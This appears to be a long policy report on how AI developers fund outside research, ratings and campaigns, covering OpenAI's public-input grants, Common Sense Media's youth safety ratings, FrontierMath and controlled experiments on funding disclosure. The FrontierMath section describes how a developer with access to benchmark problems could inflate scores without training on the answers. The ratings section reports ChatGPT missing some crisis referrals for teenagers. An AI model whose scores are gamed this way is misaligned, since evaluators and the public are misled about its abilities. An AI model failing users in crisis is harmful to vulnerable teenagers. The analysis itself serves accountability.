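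To study requests for legal advice, the team collected 33 starting cases. Some came from a legal advice forum on Reddit, and a team member who is an attorney wrote others. The team showed sample AI responses to 20 attorneys, legal scholars and law students, who met in six groups and listed what makes a response appropriate. For the Canadian question, relevant considerations might include whether the user wants impartial information and whether the information needs to be recent. The team could then change these details to create different versions of each case. In one version the user might want a neutral summary, and in another the user might be a campaign manager who wants help promoting the party.

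Next, members of the public sort possible responses by how desirable they are, and these judgements become precedents. A model given a new request would look up similar cases and discard those that didn't apply. Feng gives the number of experts but no measured results for the finished method, so the account is better evidence that the team could build a collection of cases than that the collection improves a model's behaviour.

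A family doctor in the audience objected that whoever selects the cases can introduce bias. Feng agreed and suggested letting a representative group propose cases and vote on them. Teddy Lee, a product manager on OpenAI's team for public input, added that experts may know how to encourage an outcome without being the right people to choose it. For example, a psychologist may know how to persuade a distressed user to see a therapist, but whether a chatbot should try to is partly a question of values.

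Rappler's project held more than a dozen consultations across the Philippines, some moderated by a person and some by ChatGPT. Rappler reported that Whisper, OpenAI's transcription tool, made errors in Filipino languages that significantly changed participants' meaning. Participants also found the human-led sessions more engaging and trustworthy. OpenAI repeated the transcription finding in its own summary of the programme. This is a documented case of a developer publicising a grantee's unfavourable result, although companies usually welcome reports of this kind of fault.

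### What OpenAI did with the results

OpenAI has made many promises about public input and kept some of them. The main place to look for results is the Model Spec, where since 2024 OpenAI has described how it wants its models to behave.

| Date | Stated intention | Documented action |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Use the experiments as the basis for a more global and ambitious process | Funded ten prototypes and later shared their code |
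| January 2024 | Build a system that feeds public input into its models, and run pilots of the teams' prototypes | Announced a "Collective Alignment" team |
| August 2025 | Expand its surveys to more people and perspectives | Surveyed about 1,000 people, released the data and announced changes to the Model Spec |
| March 2026 | Invest in public feedback, including collective alignment | Reported that public feedback, including "democratic inputs", had led to changes in the Spec |
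| October 2026 | Keep improving the Spec through research, use and feedback | Reorganised the Spec around five values |

The 2025 survey is the clearest evidence of any effect on the rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how participants in 19 countries reviewed between five and 20 invented prompts, ranking four possible responses to each and explaining their choice. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time, and disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

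The 80% figure probably overstates how well the Spec matches public opinion. OpenAI noted that the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, which likely affected how it read the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the model's earlier training. Asking the same model to rank the responses without the Spec would show how much of the agreement does.

OpenAI's researchers, partly with the help of AI models, turned the disagreements into proposals for internal review. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, one adopted change clarified that OpenAI's models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or candidate. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes the same change and two that OpenAI did not adopt. Many participants wanted the models to produce more political content tailored to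 particular people, but OpenAI turned this down because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off until it had done more research and product work.

The change that went through mostly clarified an existing rule, while OpenAI kept control where participants wanted a different rule. OpenAI had a respectable reason for caution, because participants judged one exchange at a time, and someone who sees nothing wrong with a single tailored message might feel differently about ten million of them.

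It is harder to trace any of this to a particular grantee. In the survey, as in the Case Law project, people judged responses to specific requests instead of commenting on principles. Lee had also said in 2024 that OpenAI's new system would build on ideas from the grants, including Case Law. But OpenAI does not credit the method to any one team in its account of the survey, so the resemblance only suggests a link.

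The connection is weaker still for the Spec of October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes OpenAI as writing the Spec itself and learning from research, real-world use and feedback. It mentions no new survey or public deliberation, though OpenAI may have drawn on earlier ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found that the chain of command, which determines whose instructions a model follows, was fundamentally unchanged. The new version dropped whole sections on loving humanity and being curious. Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had treated these as matters of style when they are matters of value. The 2023 programme was supposed to let the public discuss values.

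### Who had a say

Legitimacy, as defined earlier, depends on who took part, how they made the rules and what came of it. At the demonstration day, an OpenAI speaker told the teams that the company had to ask who has "the authority and legitimacy to create such a system", and that it had given them the job of finding out. This was candid, but it also meant that OpenAI had appointed the people who would answer a question about its own authority.

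OpenAI had less control over the questions in 2023 than its list of topics suggests, because teams could write their own. The Recursive Public team asked participants what should be on the agenda. The participants largely agreed that many kinds of people should take part in global discussions of AI regulation, but disagreed about whether to pursue superintelligence. Neither subject is about how a chatbot should answer a question. OpenAI also took part in an assembly whose online forum took its agenda from a survey of 1,000 Americans, according to a transcript from PDIS, a Taiwanese government site.

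By comparison, the 2025 survey gave the public less say. OpenAI selected the prompts and generated the responses. Participants could write their own criteria for a good response, but they had no obvious way to say that OpenAI had asked about the wrong things.

The survey covered 19 countries, but about a third of the participants lived in the United States, leaving an average of about 37 for each of the others. That isn't enough to establish what Kenyans or Chileans want from a chatbot, especially since everyone had to be able to read English. There is also no single public view to find. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used the participants' criteria to score new responses, and people preferred the higher-scoring of two responses only a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The short version of the criteria, which keeps only the most popular compatible ones,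 often reflects the dominant views in the group.

Outsiders can check much of this work. The 2023 teams published their code and reports. Hitzig and colleagues released 986 prompts with about 15,000 criteria and invited other researchers to try different ways of combining them, which could lead to different conclusions about what the participants wanted. But outsiders can't check the internal review in which OpenAI weighed those wishes against its safety policies and product plans. OpenAI also never showed participants the final proposals to ask whether it had understood them correctly. It acknowledged this, and that a process with so many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy".

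None of these exercises bound OpenAI. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change and that a broad group of its staff approves the final version. The public can comment but has no vote or veto. In 2025 OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to the rules with the highest authority, which users can't override, so public input has the least effect on those rules.

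Anthropic ran a comparable experiment in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that designs ways for the public to help govern technology. In his 2024 talk, Lee cited it as an example of sharing influence over AI governance. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles through Polis, an online tool that finds points of agreement between opposed groups. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the resulting "constitution", a step that OpenAI's grants did not require. It later added a principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude 3. However, Anthropic alone decided which principles to carry into its products, so the public's input did not bind the company, much as with OpenAI's grants.

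### Consent or a first step

Critics could argue that exercises like these make it look as if the public consented to decisions a company had already made. OpenAI itself warned applicants about this risk, which it called "participation washing". The company also stood to gain from sharing governance. Lee's personal list of reasons for doing so began with benefits to humanity, but it also included greater trust, more sales in local markets, and a better chance of keeping legislators from taking "more severe action". The original call described public input as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute for it. Lee's reasoning doesn't contradict that, but it shows how a company could hope that seeking public input would lead to less regulation.

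The argument against making the results binding is that nobody in 2023 knew how to run such a process well, so it would have been reckless to bind a product used around the world to the first attempt. The teams' own findings support this. They reported problems, and OpenAI would have had to act on some of the resulting errors if it had promised to follow the results. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Majority votes overrode people with strong objections, and in Rappler's sessions the software sometimes garbled what people said.

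The reply is convincing for the 2023 grants. OpenAI had no finished set of rules for the teams to endorse, since the first Model Spec came out the following year, and it said openly that the results would not be binding. The teams also published findings that showed the limits of public consultation and of OpenAI's technology.

The charge is stronger against the 2025 survey, because by then there was a document to endorse. OpenAI's headline finding was that people "largely agree with the Spec". Participants had not been asked to read the Spec. They ranked responses that OpenAI had selected, and OpenAI used one of its models to infer what the Spec implied. Their rankings are useful evidence of people's preferences, but they are not the kind of agreement that would give a rule any standing with those people.

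The argument that a first step need not be binding also gets weaker with time. More than three years after the call, OpenAI's staff still make every final decision. OpenAI could give up some control without handing the Spec to a panel of 1,000 people. It could let an outside body choose the prompts, show participants the proposed changes before adopting them, or commit in advance to answer publicly, with reasons, any proposal that wins support across every group surveyed. It has already done part of this last option voluntarily by explaining why it turned down tailored political content. A commitment made before the survey would be worth more, because OpenAI would also have to answer proposals it found inconvenient.

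## Case reports: think tanks, a child-safety institute and a benchmark maker

OpenAI's experiments with public input produced methods for writing OpenAI's own rules. Developers also pay for work that outsiders are supposed to be able to rely on, such as policy papers, product ratings and tests of what a model can do. Three of the four cases below involve such work. The fourth is an advocacy campaign that did no research. It is a useful contrast because OpenAI paid for it without making this clear to the groups whose support it sought.

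| | Policy grants | Youth AI Safety Institute | FrontierMath | Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer gave | $1 million and up to $1 million in credits | An undisclosed part of a $20 million annual budget | An undisclosed fee and technical advice | Reportedly all the money |
| What it could gain | Public work on its own proposals | Credibility and free safety tests | 300 problems, most with solutions | Other groups' endorsements |
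| When the public learned of the funding | With the awards | At the launch | The month after the launch | When a newspaper reported it |
| Who controlled the output | The grantees, on the published terms | The institute | Epoch AI controls its test results; OpenAI owns the problems | Not clear |
| Result so far | Due in 2027 | The worst rating for a funder's product | New disclosure rules and a corrected benchmark | At least two groups left |

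### OpenAI's policy grants

The August 2026 grants support work on ideas from *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which OpenAI published that April. The average award would pay one researcher for most of six months.

The conservative American Enterprise Institute will spend its grant on a joint project with the liberal Urban Institute, according to Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*. The two will write scenarios for mild, moderate and severe disruption of American jobs, and match early signs of each to possible policies. The centre-left Progressive Policy Institute will design benefits that people keep when they change jobs, including "livelihood insurance" that pays out when a whole occupation changes. Other grantees include the Tax Foundation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Centre for European Policy Studies.

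OpenAI named every recipient and summarised every project when it made the awards. It gave the total but not each recipient's share, and did not publish the agreements. The announcement mentions no right to review drafts or approve conclusions.

The requirement to start from one of OpenAI's ideas gave the company more influence over the questions. The Abundance Institute, for example, will study how American states can expand their electricity supply to meet demand from data centres while producing local benefits. Its project assumes that states should meet this demand, though it could find that most are doing so badly. A group that wanted to ask whether states should build fewer data centres would have needed another funder. Similarly, the Institute for Security and Technology's criteria for stepping in when an AI system improves itself do not address whether anyone should build such a system.

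The call also affected applicants who won nothing. OpenAI received more than 400 responses and made 14 awards, so for every successful applicant, at least 27 unsuccessful ones had fitted a project to an OpenAI idea. The effect on the field was small if most of them relabelled work they had already planned. But if some now carry out their projects with other money, OpenAI will have influenced research it didn't fund.

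None of this determines what the grantees will conclude. The Tax Foundation will judge ways of taxing an AI economy by criteria such as neutrality and simplicity, and could easily find that OpenAI's ideas don't meet them. IMPA, a Brazilian mathematics institute, will evaluate a "Right to AI", while the European Centre for International Political Economy will develop a practical framework for one. Both are free to criticise the idea, but IMPA could more naturally reject it, since the European Centre's task is to work out how to put it into practice.

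Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Chalfant that such organisations could serve as "laboratories of democracy". OpenAI published the awards under its Global Affairs heading, alongside its statements on political advocacy. That makes the programme look closer to its dealings with governments than to its scientific work, although it doesn't make the grantees' research any worse.

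OpenAI expects results in 2027. If several of the 14 grantees reject the proposals they studied, that will be good evidence that they were free to do so. If all of them approve, it will be hard to know whether the proposals were good, the selection favoured sympathetic grantees, or the grantees were reluctant to criticise their funder. Neither outcome would reveal much about questions that no grantee studied.

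### The Youth AI Safety Institute

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises parents on films, television and technology, launched its Youth AI Safety Institute on 5 May 2026. The institute sets safety standards for AI products that children use, tests the products and publishes ratings. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, put the institute's annual budget at $20 million.

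When Common Sense Media (2026) announced the Youth AI Safety Institute, it listed Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest as "industry-related funders", and also named the Walton Family Foundation and several wealthy financiers as funders. The institute's *We're crash-testing AI* adds that some funders make products the institute tests. Neither document gives amounts, so outsiders can't calculate the developers' share of the budget or tell how much the institute depends on it.

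The institute was right to group the OpenAI Foundation with industry. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

The funders gain some credibility by supporting an outside inspector, and all three industry funders supplied approving quotations for the launch. All developers, including those that gave nothing, will also be able to run the institute's open-source safety tests on their own models.

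The institute claims complete editorial independence and sole responsibility for its standards and evaluations. Its conflict-of-interest policy bars current employees and affiliates of funders from its board of advisors. Like the AI Evaluator Forum's question about employment, the rule covers only the present, so someone who left a funder last month could join. The institute also has some practical protection because it tested ChatGPT through accounts registered to teenagers, which did not depend on private access that OpenAI could withdraw. However, it does want developers to adopt its standards.

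#### Ratings before and after the funding

The ratings allow a rough comparison. The dates below come from the Youth AI Safety Institute's home page and its report on ChatGPT for Teens, except for ChatGPT-5, whose rating Hendrix reported on 21 May.

| Product | Maker | Is the maker a funder? | Rating | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | xAI | Not listed | Unacceptable risk | 22 January 2026 |
| Claude | Anthropic | Yes | Moderate risk | 25 March 2026 |
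| ChatGPT-5 | OpenAI | Through its foundation | High risk | By 21 May 2026 |
| AI features in Google Search | Google | Not listed | Unacceptable risk | 14 July 2026 |
| ChatGPT for Teens | OpenAI | Through its foundation | Unacceptable risk | 7 October 2026 |

Anthropic, a funder, has the mildest rating in the table, while xAI and Google, which are not listed as funders, have the worst. This could raise the suspicion that funding influenced the ratings. Common Sense Media rated Claude six weeks before it announced Anthropic's support, but the two may already have been discussing the money in March. A new rating of Claude would be more informative.

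OpenAI's rating got worse after its foundation's support became public, which is evidence against the simplest fear, that a developer's money buys a good rating. But the change doesn't isolate the funding's effect, because ChatGPT for Teens is a newer set of features than the version rated "high risk", and the institute may have changed its tests. An institute with developers among its funders also has an unusual reason to rate one of them harshly, since a harsh rating is the most convincing proof of independence it can offer.

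#### The dispute over ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of settings and safeguards for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to people aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes running the same prompts before and after the launch, more than 4,000 in all. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. But after the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer teenagers to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where testers thought it should have. Testers also discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. The institute asked OpenAI to stop marketing the product and keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe.

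OpenAI disputed the method, saying that much of the alert testing took place before the parent and teenager accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). The institute, which did receive alerts on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics, suspected instead that the system responds more to a long history than to the severity of a single message. Either explanation would account for alerts on old accounts and none on new ones. The institute could test which is right by linking an account, leaving it idle for a week and then holding one explicit conversation.

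OpenAI's answer on crisis referrals is weaker. It said its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline information displayed to users under 18. That could be true even if ChatGPT still failed to show it in a quarter of the cases that needed it.

The two sides also disagreed about what the product was for. Parents can set Study Hours, during which ChatGPT gives hints instead of answers, but teenagers can leave that mode. The institute counted this as a failed control, while OpenAI said it had made the feature flexible on purpose. Tom Siegel, the institute's head, told Fried that the August launch looked like a marketing announcement without enough engineering behind it.

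The dispute is over testing methods and product design, and nothing in it suggests that OpenAI had any say over the report. This is consistent with Common Sense Media's head of AI, Bruce Reed, telling Hendrix in May that companies would have no influence on tests, results or publication. The writer Gruber (2026) wished the institute luck but was sceptical of "the foxes funding the henhouse inspectors".

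Readers may never see the disclosure that would let them judge this for themselves. The assessment's summary mentions funding from makers of some of the technologies it evaluates but doesn't name OpenAI. Fried's article about the rating doesn't mention the funding. The omission probably didn't help OpenAI, since a harsh verdict is more persuasive from an organisation that the company's foundation supports. It would matter much more if the rating had been favourable.

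On 12 November, five weeks after the rating, OpenAI announced in *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* that it would give $2 million to a separate network of researchers. The teams will control their conclusions and publish negative findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). Nothing connects this pledge to the rating, and a company can reasonably fund more than one organisation. The OpenAI Foundation's decision on renewing its support for the institute will be a better test of its tolerance for criticism.

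### FrontierMath

OpenAI paid Epoch AI to produce FrontierMath, a set of 300 very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, and also gave technical advice. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the problems and has both the questions and the solutions, except that Epoch AI would withhold the solutions to a final set of 50. Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It can test any company's models on them and publish the scores, so OpenAI's competitors are tested on problems that OpenAI can study in advance.

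Companies often commission tests, and this one might have caused little trouble if it had been public, but the contract barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI publicly without its permission. Epoch AI asked for permission before launching the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only ahead of OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI then added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

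In January 2025, a contractor on the project complained in a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that mathematicians had signed agreements to keep their problems secret without learning of OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in a reply and wrote that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder and treated openness with contributors as non-negotiable.

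Epoch AI later acknowledged that the contract had always left it free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, as long as it didn't name the company, but it had told only some of them. This mattered to people who might have refused the work if they had known. One reply to the post argued that some contributors probably thought they were helping to warn the world about dangerous capabilities, when they were also giving a developer a target to aim at.

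#### What access to the problems could do

A developer could cheat by training a model on the answers. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed not to do this, but only verbally. Several people who replied to the post were more worried about a subtler use, in which a developer tests dozens of small experimental models on the problems and keeps whichever design changes raise the score. The final model then does better on the benchmark without being trained on the answers. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o3.

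The held-out set was supposed to settle such doubts, but Epoch AI's staff described it inconsistently. Besiroglu wrote as though the set already existed, while Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that the team was still developing it. Glazer thought o3's score was legitimate, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before its own evaluation. He also expected to test o3 on problems OpenAI had never seen. A few days later, Epoch AI clarified that OpenAI would receive the 50 questions but not the solutions.

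The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called this an illusion of a held-out set, because OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve the 50 problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take several days, so a few months of expert time might cover all 50, which OpenAI could easily afford. Romer had no evidence that OpenAI paid for solutions. He also predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment of o3, although by Epoch AI's account the contract left it free to test any model. But he was right that the arrangement relied on trust, which Epoch AI could have avoided by keeping the questions secret as well as the answers.

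#### What Epoch AI changed

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. It now publishes a list of its larger contracts, without the prices. It has continued to work for OpenAI, and the list includes two FrontierMath contracts with the company in 2026. The benchmark's page has a standing notice that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it, so readers no longer have to find the contract's history on a forum.

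Coefficient Giving also supported the benchmark, with $70,000 for improvements in March 2025, and Schmidt Sciences paid for a pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems in December 2025. The name suggests that those problems are unsolved, in which case no sponsor could hold an answer key. OpenAI is still involved in that project through one of its 2026 contracts, which is for a verifier that presumably checks proposed solutions.

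In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's involvement caused the errors, and they may have distorted scores more than OpenAI's access did. The other 2026 contract was for an audit of FrontierMath's data, so the sponsor may have helped to correct the benchmark.

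### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

The coalition formed after OpenAI and Common Sense Media set aside a political dispute in California. In 2025, OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a children's safety bill that Common Sense Media co-sponsored, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. The two organisations then prepared rival ballot measures. On 9 January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that they had merged them into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would require companies to estimate users' ages and protect children from emotional manipulation. OpenAI reportedly pledged $10 million to the campaign.

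The San Francisco Standard later found that OpenAI had "entirely funded" the coalition promoting these policies, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*. Mysterium VPN, a privacy software company, adds in a fuller summary that three OpenAI lawyers formed the political committee behind the coalition on 8 January, the day before the joint announcement. Emails to child safety groups in February described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense". When the coalition launched publicly on 17 March, neither its home page nor its member list mentioned OpenAI.

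By then the sponsors had put the ballot measure on hold and turned to the state legislature. According to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*, the coalition asked groups in March to endorse a list of policy priorities, which the Standard called "vague but fairly uncontroversial". At least two groups withdrew after learning where the money came from.

Some later headlines mistakenly called these groups research organisations. They were child safety and other advocacy groups, and the coalition wanted to use their names rather than their findings. The case is therefore poor evidence about research, but good evidence of what a sponsor can gain when people don't know who it is. In a passage reproduced in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, NBC Bay Area described OpenAI as "joining forces" with the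 coalition. Viewers were unlikely to guess from this that the company was paying for it.

OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo before publication. It had publicly announced its support for the ballot measure in January, jointly with Common Sense Media. The priorities were mild, and some groups might have endorsed them whoever paid. But the withdrawals show that the funding mattered to at least two groups. One nonprofit leader told the Standard that the emails were "pretty misleading".

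EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, and other groups that knew about OpenAI's role asked the company to withdraw the ballot measure. They argued that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. Several families were suing OpenAI at the time over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations of teenagers. A group deciding whether to lend its name to a related campaign would reasonably want to know that a defendant in those cases was funding it.

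In June, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) called on advocacy groups to be honest about whom they represent and to avoid astroturfing (presenting a sponsored campaign as a grassroots one). The statement does not mention the coalition. In it, OpenAI promised to argue for its policies in its own name. On 28 August, it sent Newsom a letter on its own letterhead asking him to support Senate Bill 1119, on children's safety and companion chatbots (OpenAI, 2026). It is not clear how much the coalition contributed to that bill.

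Within a few months, Common Sense Media and money linked to OpenAI were involved in two efforts on the same subject, the coalition and the Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute named its donors in its first announcement, so critics could argue about them from the start, whereas groups that joined the coalition had to find out for themselves who funded it.

### Mechanisms and frequency

The rating of ChatGPT for Teens shows that an organisation can take money from a developer's foundation and still publish a damning report on that developer. Good intentions don't guarantee that a research organisation will disclose its sponsor, however. Epoch AI's staff wanted to name OpenAI as the sponsor of FrontierMath but had signed a contract that stopped them.

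These case reports can't show how often either thing happens. All four involve OpenAI or its foundation, so they reveal little about how Google or xAI treats the organisations it pays. They also aren't a random sample. OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced two of them, and the other two became controversial because a contractor and a newspaper objected to what they had found.

These four cases can't show how often developers hide their role in funding arrangements with outside organisations. If there were 200 such arrangements, the four cases would look the same whether developers had hidden their role in two of the 200 or in 60. To tell the difference, a researcher would need a list of all 200, a random sample from it, and the contract for each arrangement in the sample. Public lists of contracts like Epoch AI's would help in compiling the full list, but only for organisations willing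 to publish them.

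## Experiments on who pays and what is disclosed

Nearly all the controlled evidence on paying for research or advice comes from outside AI. In experiments on factory audits, drug trials and guessing games, researchers randomly assigned who paid or what people learned about the payment. A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment on whether developer funding lowers people's trust in AI research or safety evaluations. The nearest match, *LLM or Human?* (2026), examines whether trust in research summaries depends on an AI model having written them.

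### Who pays the auditor

The most relevant experiment on payment took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in India that requires its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Normally, each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollution and sends a report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, conducted with the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories around two cities to the new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

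Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool, compared with the roughly $480 that factories in the old system reported paying. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements without warning. In the second year, the researchers also tied fees to accuracy, paying about $1,050 to the most accurate half of auditors and $700 to the least accurate quarter.

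Under the old system, many audits were largely made up. A proper audit of a textile factory cost around $800, well above the going price, so auditors were probably skipping measurements. They reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for fine particles in the air, but repeat measurements found 59% over it. Most of the reported figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The state already had rules against this, including a three-year limit on auditing the same factory, and auditors who broke them could lose their licence.

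The table covers all the pollutants measured near the end of the experiment. The percentages are approximate.

| Readings within the legal limit | Factory pays | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as compliant (the gap) | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the factories that weren't paying them, so the system did not work just by attracting more honest auditors.

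Factories in the treated group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the untreated group. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Part of the difference in averages comes from a few extreme readings in the untreated group, and capping them reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

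The experiment can't show whether taking payment out of the factories' hands was enough to make auditors honest, because every treated factory got the whole package of changes. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some parts would work alone. If a central fund paid the auditors but factories still chose them, factories could still pick lenient ones. Higher fees without repeat measurements might have raised auditors' incomes without making their reports more accurate. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers introduced it for all treated factories at once, so another change at the same time could explain the rise.

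The pool held money raised for the study rather than contributions from the factories, so the experiment gives only indirect support to proposals for pooling developers' money.

Under the old system, auditors had the same incentive to secure repeat work as an AI evaluator hoping for another contract. The result for firms that worked under both systems suggests that funders and grantees should worry about incentives even when they trust the people involved.

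However, an auditor measures a quantity that somebody else can measure again. A second team could also repeat a test of an AI model, given the same version and the same access. But if a think tank concludes that governments should license frontier developers, a checker could verify its quotations and calculations but not whether the recommendation is correct, so nobody could pay a bonus for accuracy. The regulator in Gujarat could also close a factory or cut off its electricity. Usually nobody has similar power to enforce a policy paper, so a developer may not change its behaviour however honest the paper is.

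### What readers do with a funder's name

In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested how a funder's name affects trust in a study. They sent American internists summaries of trials of three invented drugs, and 269 of 503 responded. Each summary described a trial with one of three levels of rigour, according to Scientific American's *Can the Source of Funding for Medical Research Affect the Results?* It also named either a drug company or the US government's medical research agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), as the funder, or named no funder. The researchers randomly assigned the resulting nine versions for each drug.

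A trial's rigour affected doctors' ratings more than its funder did. Compared with weak trials, highly rigorous ones had nearly eight times the odds of a better rating for rigour and nearly five times the odds of a better rating for willingness to prescribe the drug. NIH-funded trials had roughly twice the odds of a better rating compared with company-funded ones. Naming a company as the funder reduced the odds of greater willingness to prescribe by 32% compared with naming no funder. MDedge reports this as doctors being "32% less likely" to prescribe, but an odds ratio on a seven-point scale doesn't translate directly into prescriptions, so the real change in behaviour could be smaller or larger.

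Some of the NIH's advantage may have come from its reputation for funding only the best proposals. The company version also described the lead author as a consultant to the company, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a research grant.

Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that doctors marked down company-funded research "similarly for high-quality studies and low-quality studies". This is a problem for careful researchers. Suppose developers fund 20 policy papers, 15 sound and five slanted, and a legislator who can't tell them apart gives each one three-quarters of the weight it would otherwise get. The sound papers then get a quarter less weight than they deserve, and the slanted ones still get too much, because they deserve none.

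The editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the study, argued that readers should judge a trial by its design and data, not its funder. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the journal's own blog, sided with the doctors, pointing out that a company can choose a weak comparison drug or leave out side effects and still produce a trial that looks rigorous. The two sides disagree about how much bias remains after a reader has judged everything visible. In policy research, quite a lot could remain, because authors rarely commit in advance to a method or an outcome. Trusting papers less when developers fund them therefore seems at least as reasonable as the same discount in medicine, although it will be unfair to some good papers.

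Two later experiments found little or no discount.

| | Kesselheim and colleagues | Buffel du Vaure and colleagues | Tijdink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 269 American internists | 354 French general practitioners | 393 Dutch psychiatrists |
| What each one read | Three summaries of invented trials | One summary of a real trial | One summary of an invented trial |
| Did they know the study was about funding? | Yes | No | No |
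| Effect of disclosing company money | Clearly lower ratings | No clear effect | No clear effect |

*Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) used 75 real trials, all company-funded and with favourable results. Naming the funder and the authors' conflicts of interest lowered doctors' confidence by 0.4 points out of ten, which could easily be chance. The researchers designed the experiment to detect only a large effect, with 118 doctors for each version, and their results are compatible with a drop of up to 1.3 points.

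In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019), psychiatrists rated the credibility of a summary at an average of 4.64 out of ten when company funding was disclosed and 4.76 when it was not. They gave an average of eight out of ten to the statement that a drug company can influence results, but apparently did not apply this belief to the summary they rated.

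Differences in what participants knew may explain much of the disagreement. Kesselheim's doctors knew that the study was about funding, so they had a reason to look for the funder's name and react to it. A busy legislative aide probably reads more as the French and Dutch doctors did. A journalist investigating a developer's influence is already looking for the funder, and may react more strongly than any of the doctors.

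Tijdink and colleagues also varied the trial's result. The psychiatrists found an unfavourable result more credible than a favourable one, by 5.10 to 4.29, and the gap was about the same whether or not a company had paid for the trial. This is some evidence that criticism of a product doesn't gain extra credibility when the product's maker funds the researchers. But the psychiatrists were judging an unfamiliar drug from an invented company, and people may react differently when a well-known organisation publicly criticises a well-known funder.

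Like the participants in all three experiments, policymakers read summaries of research and see a line about funding. But doctors are trained to judge trials, while readers of a paper on AI liability law have no equally settled ways to judge quality. Those readers might therefore rely more on the funder's name, or on whether they already agree with the conclusion.

### How advisers respond

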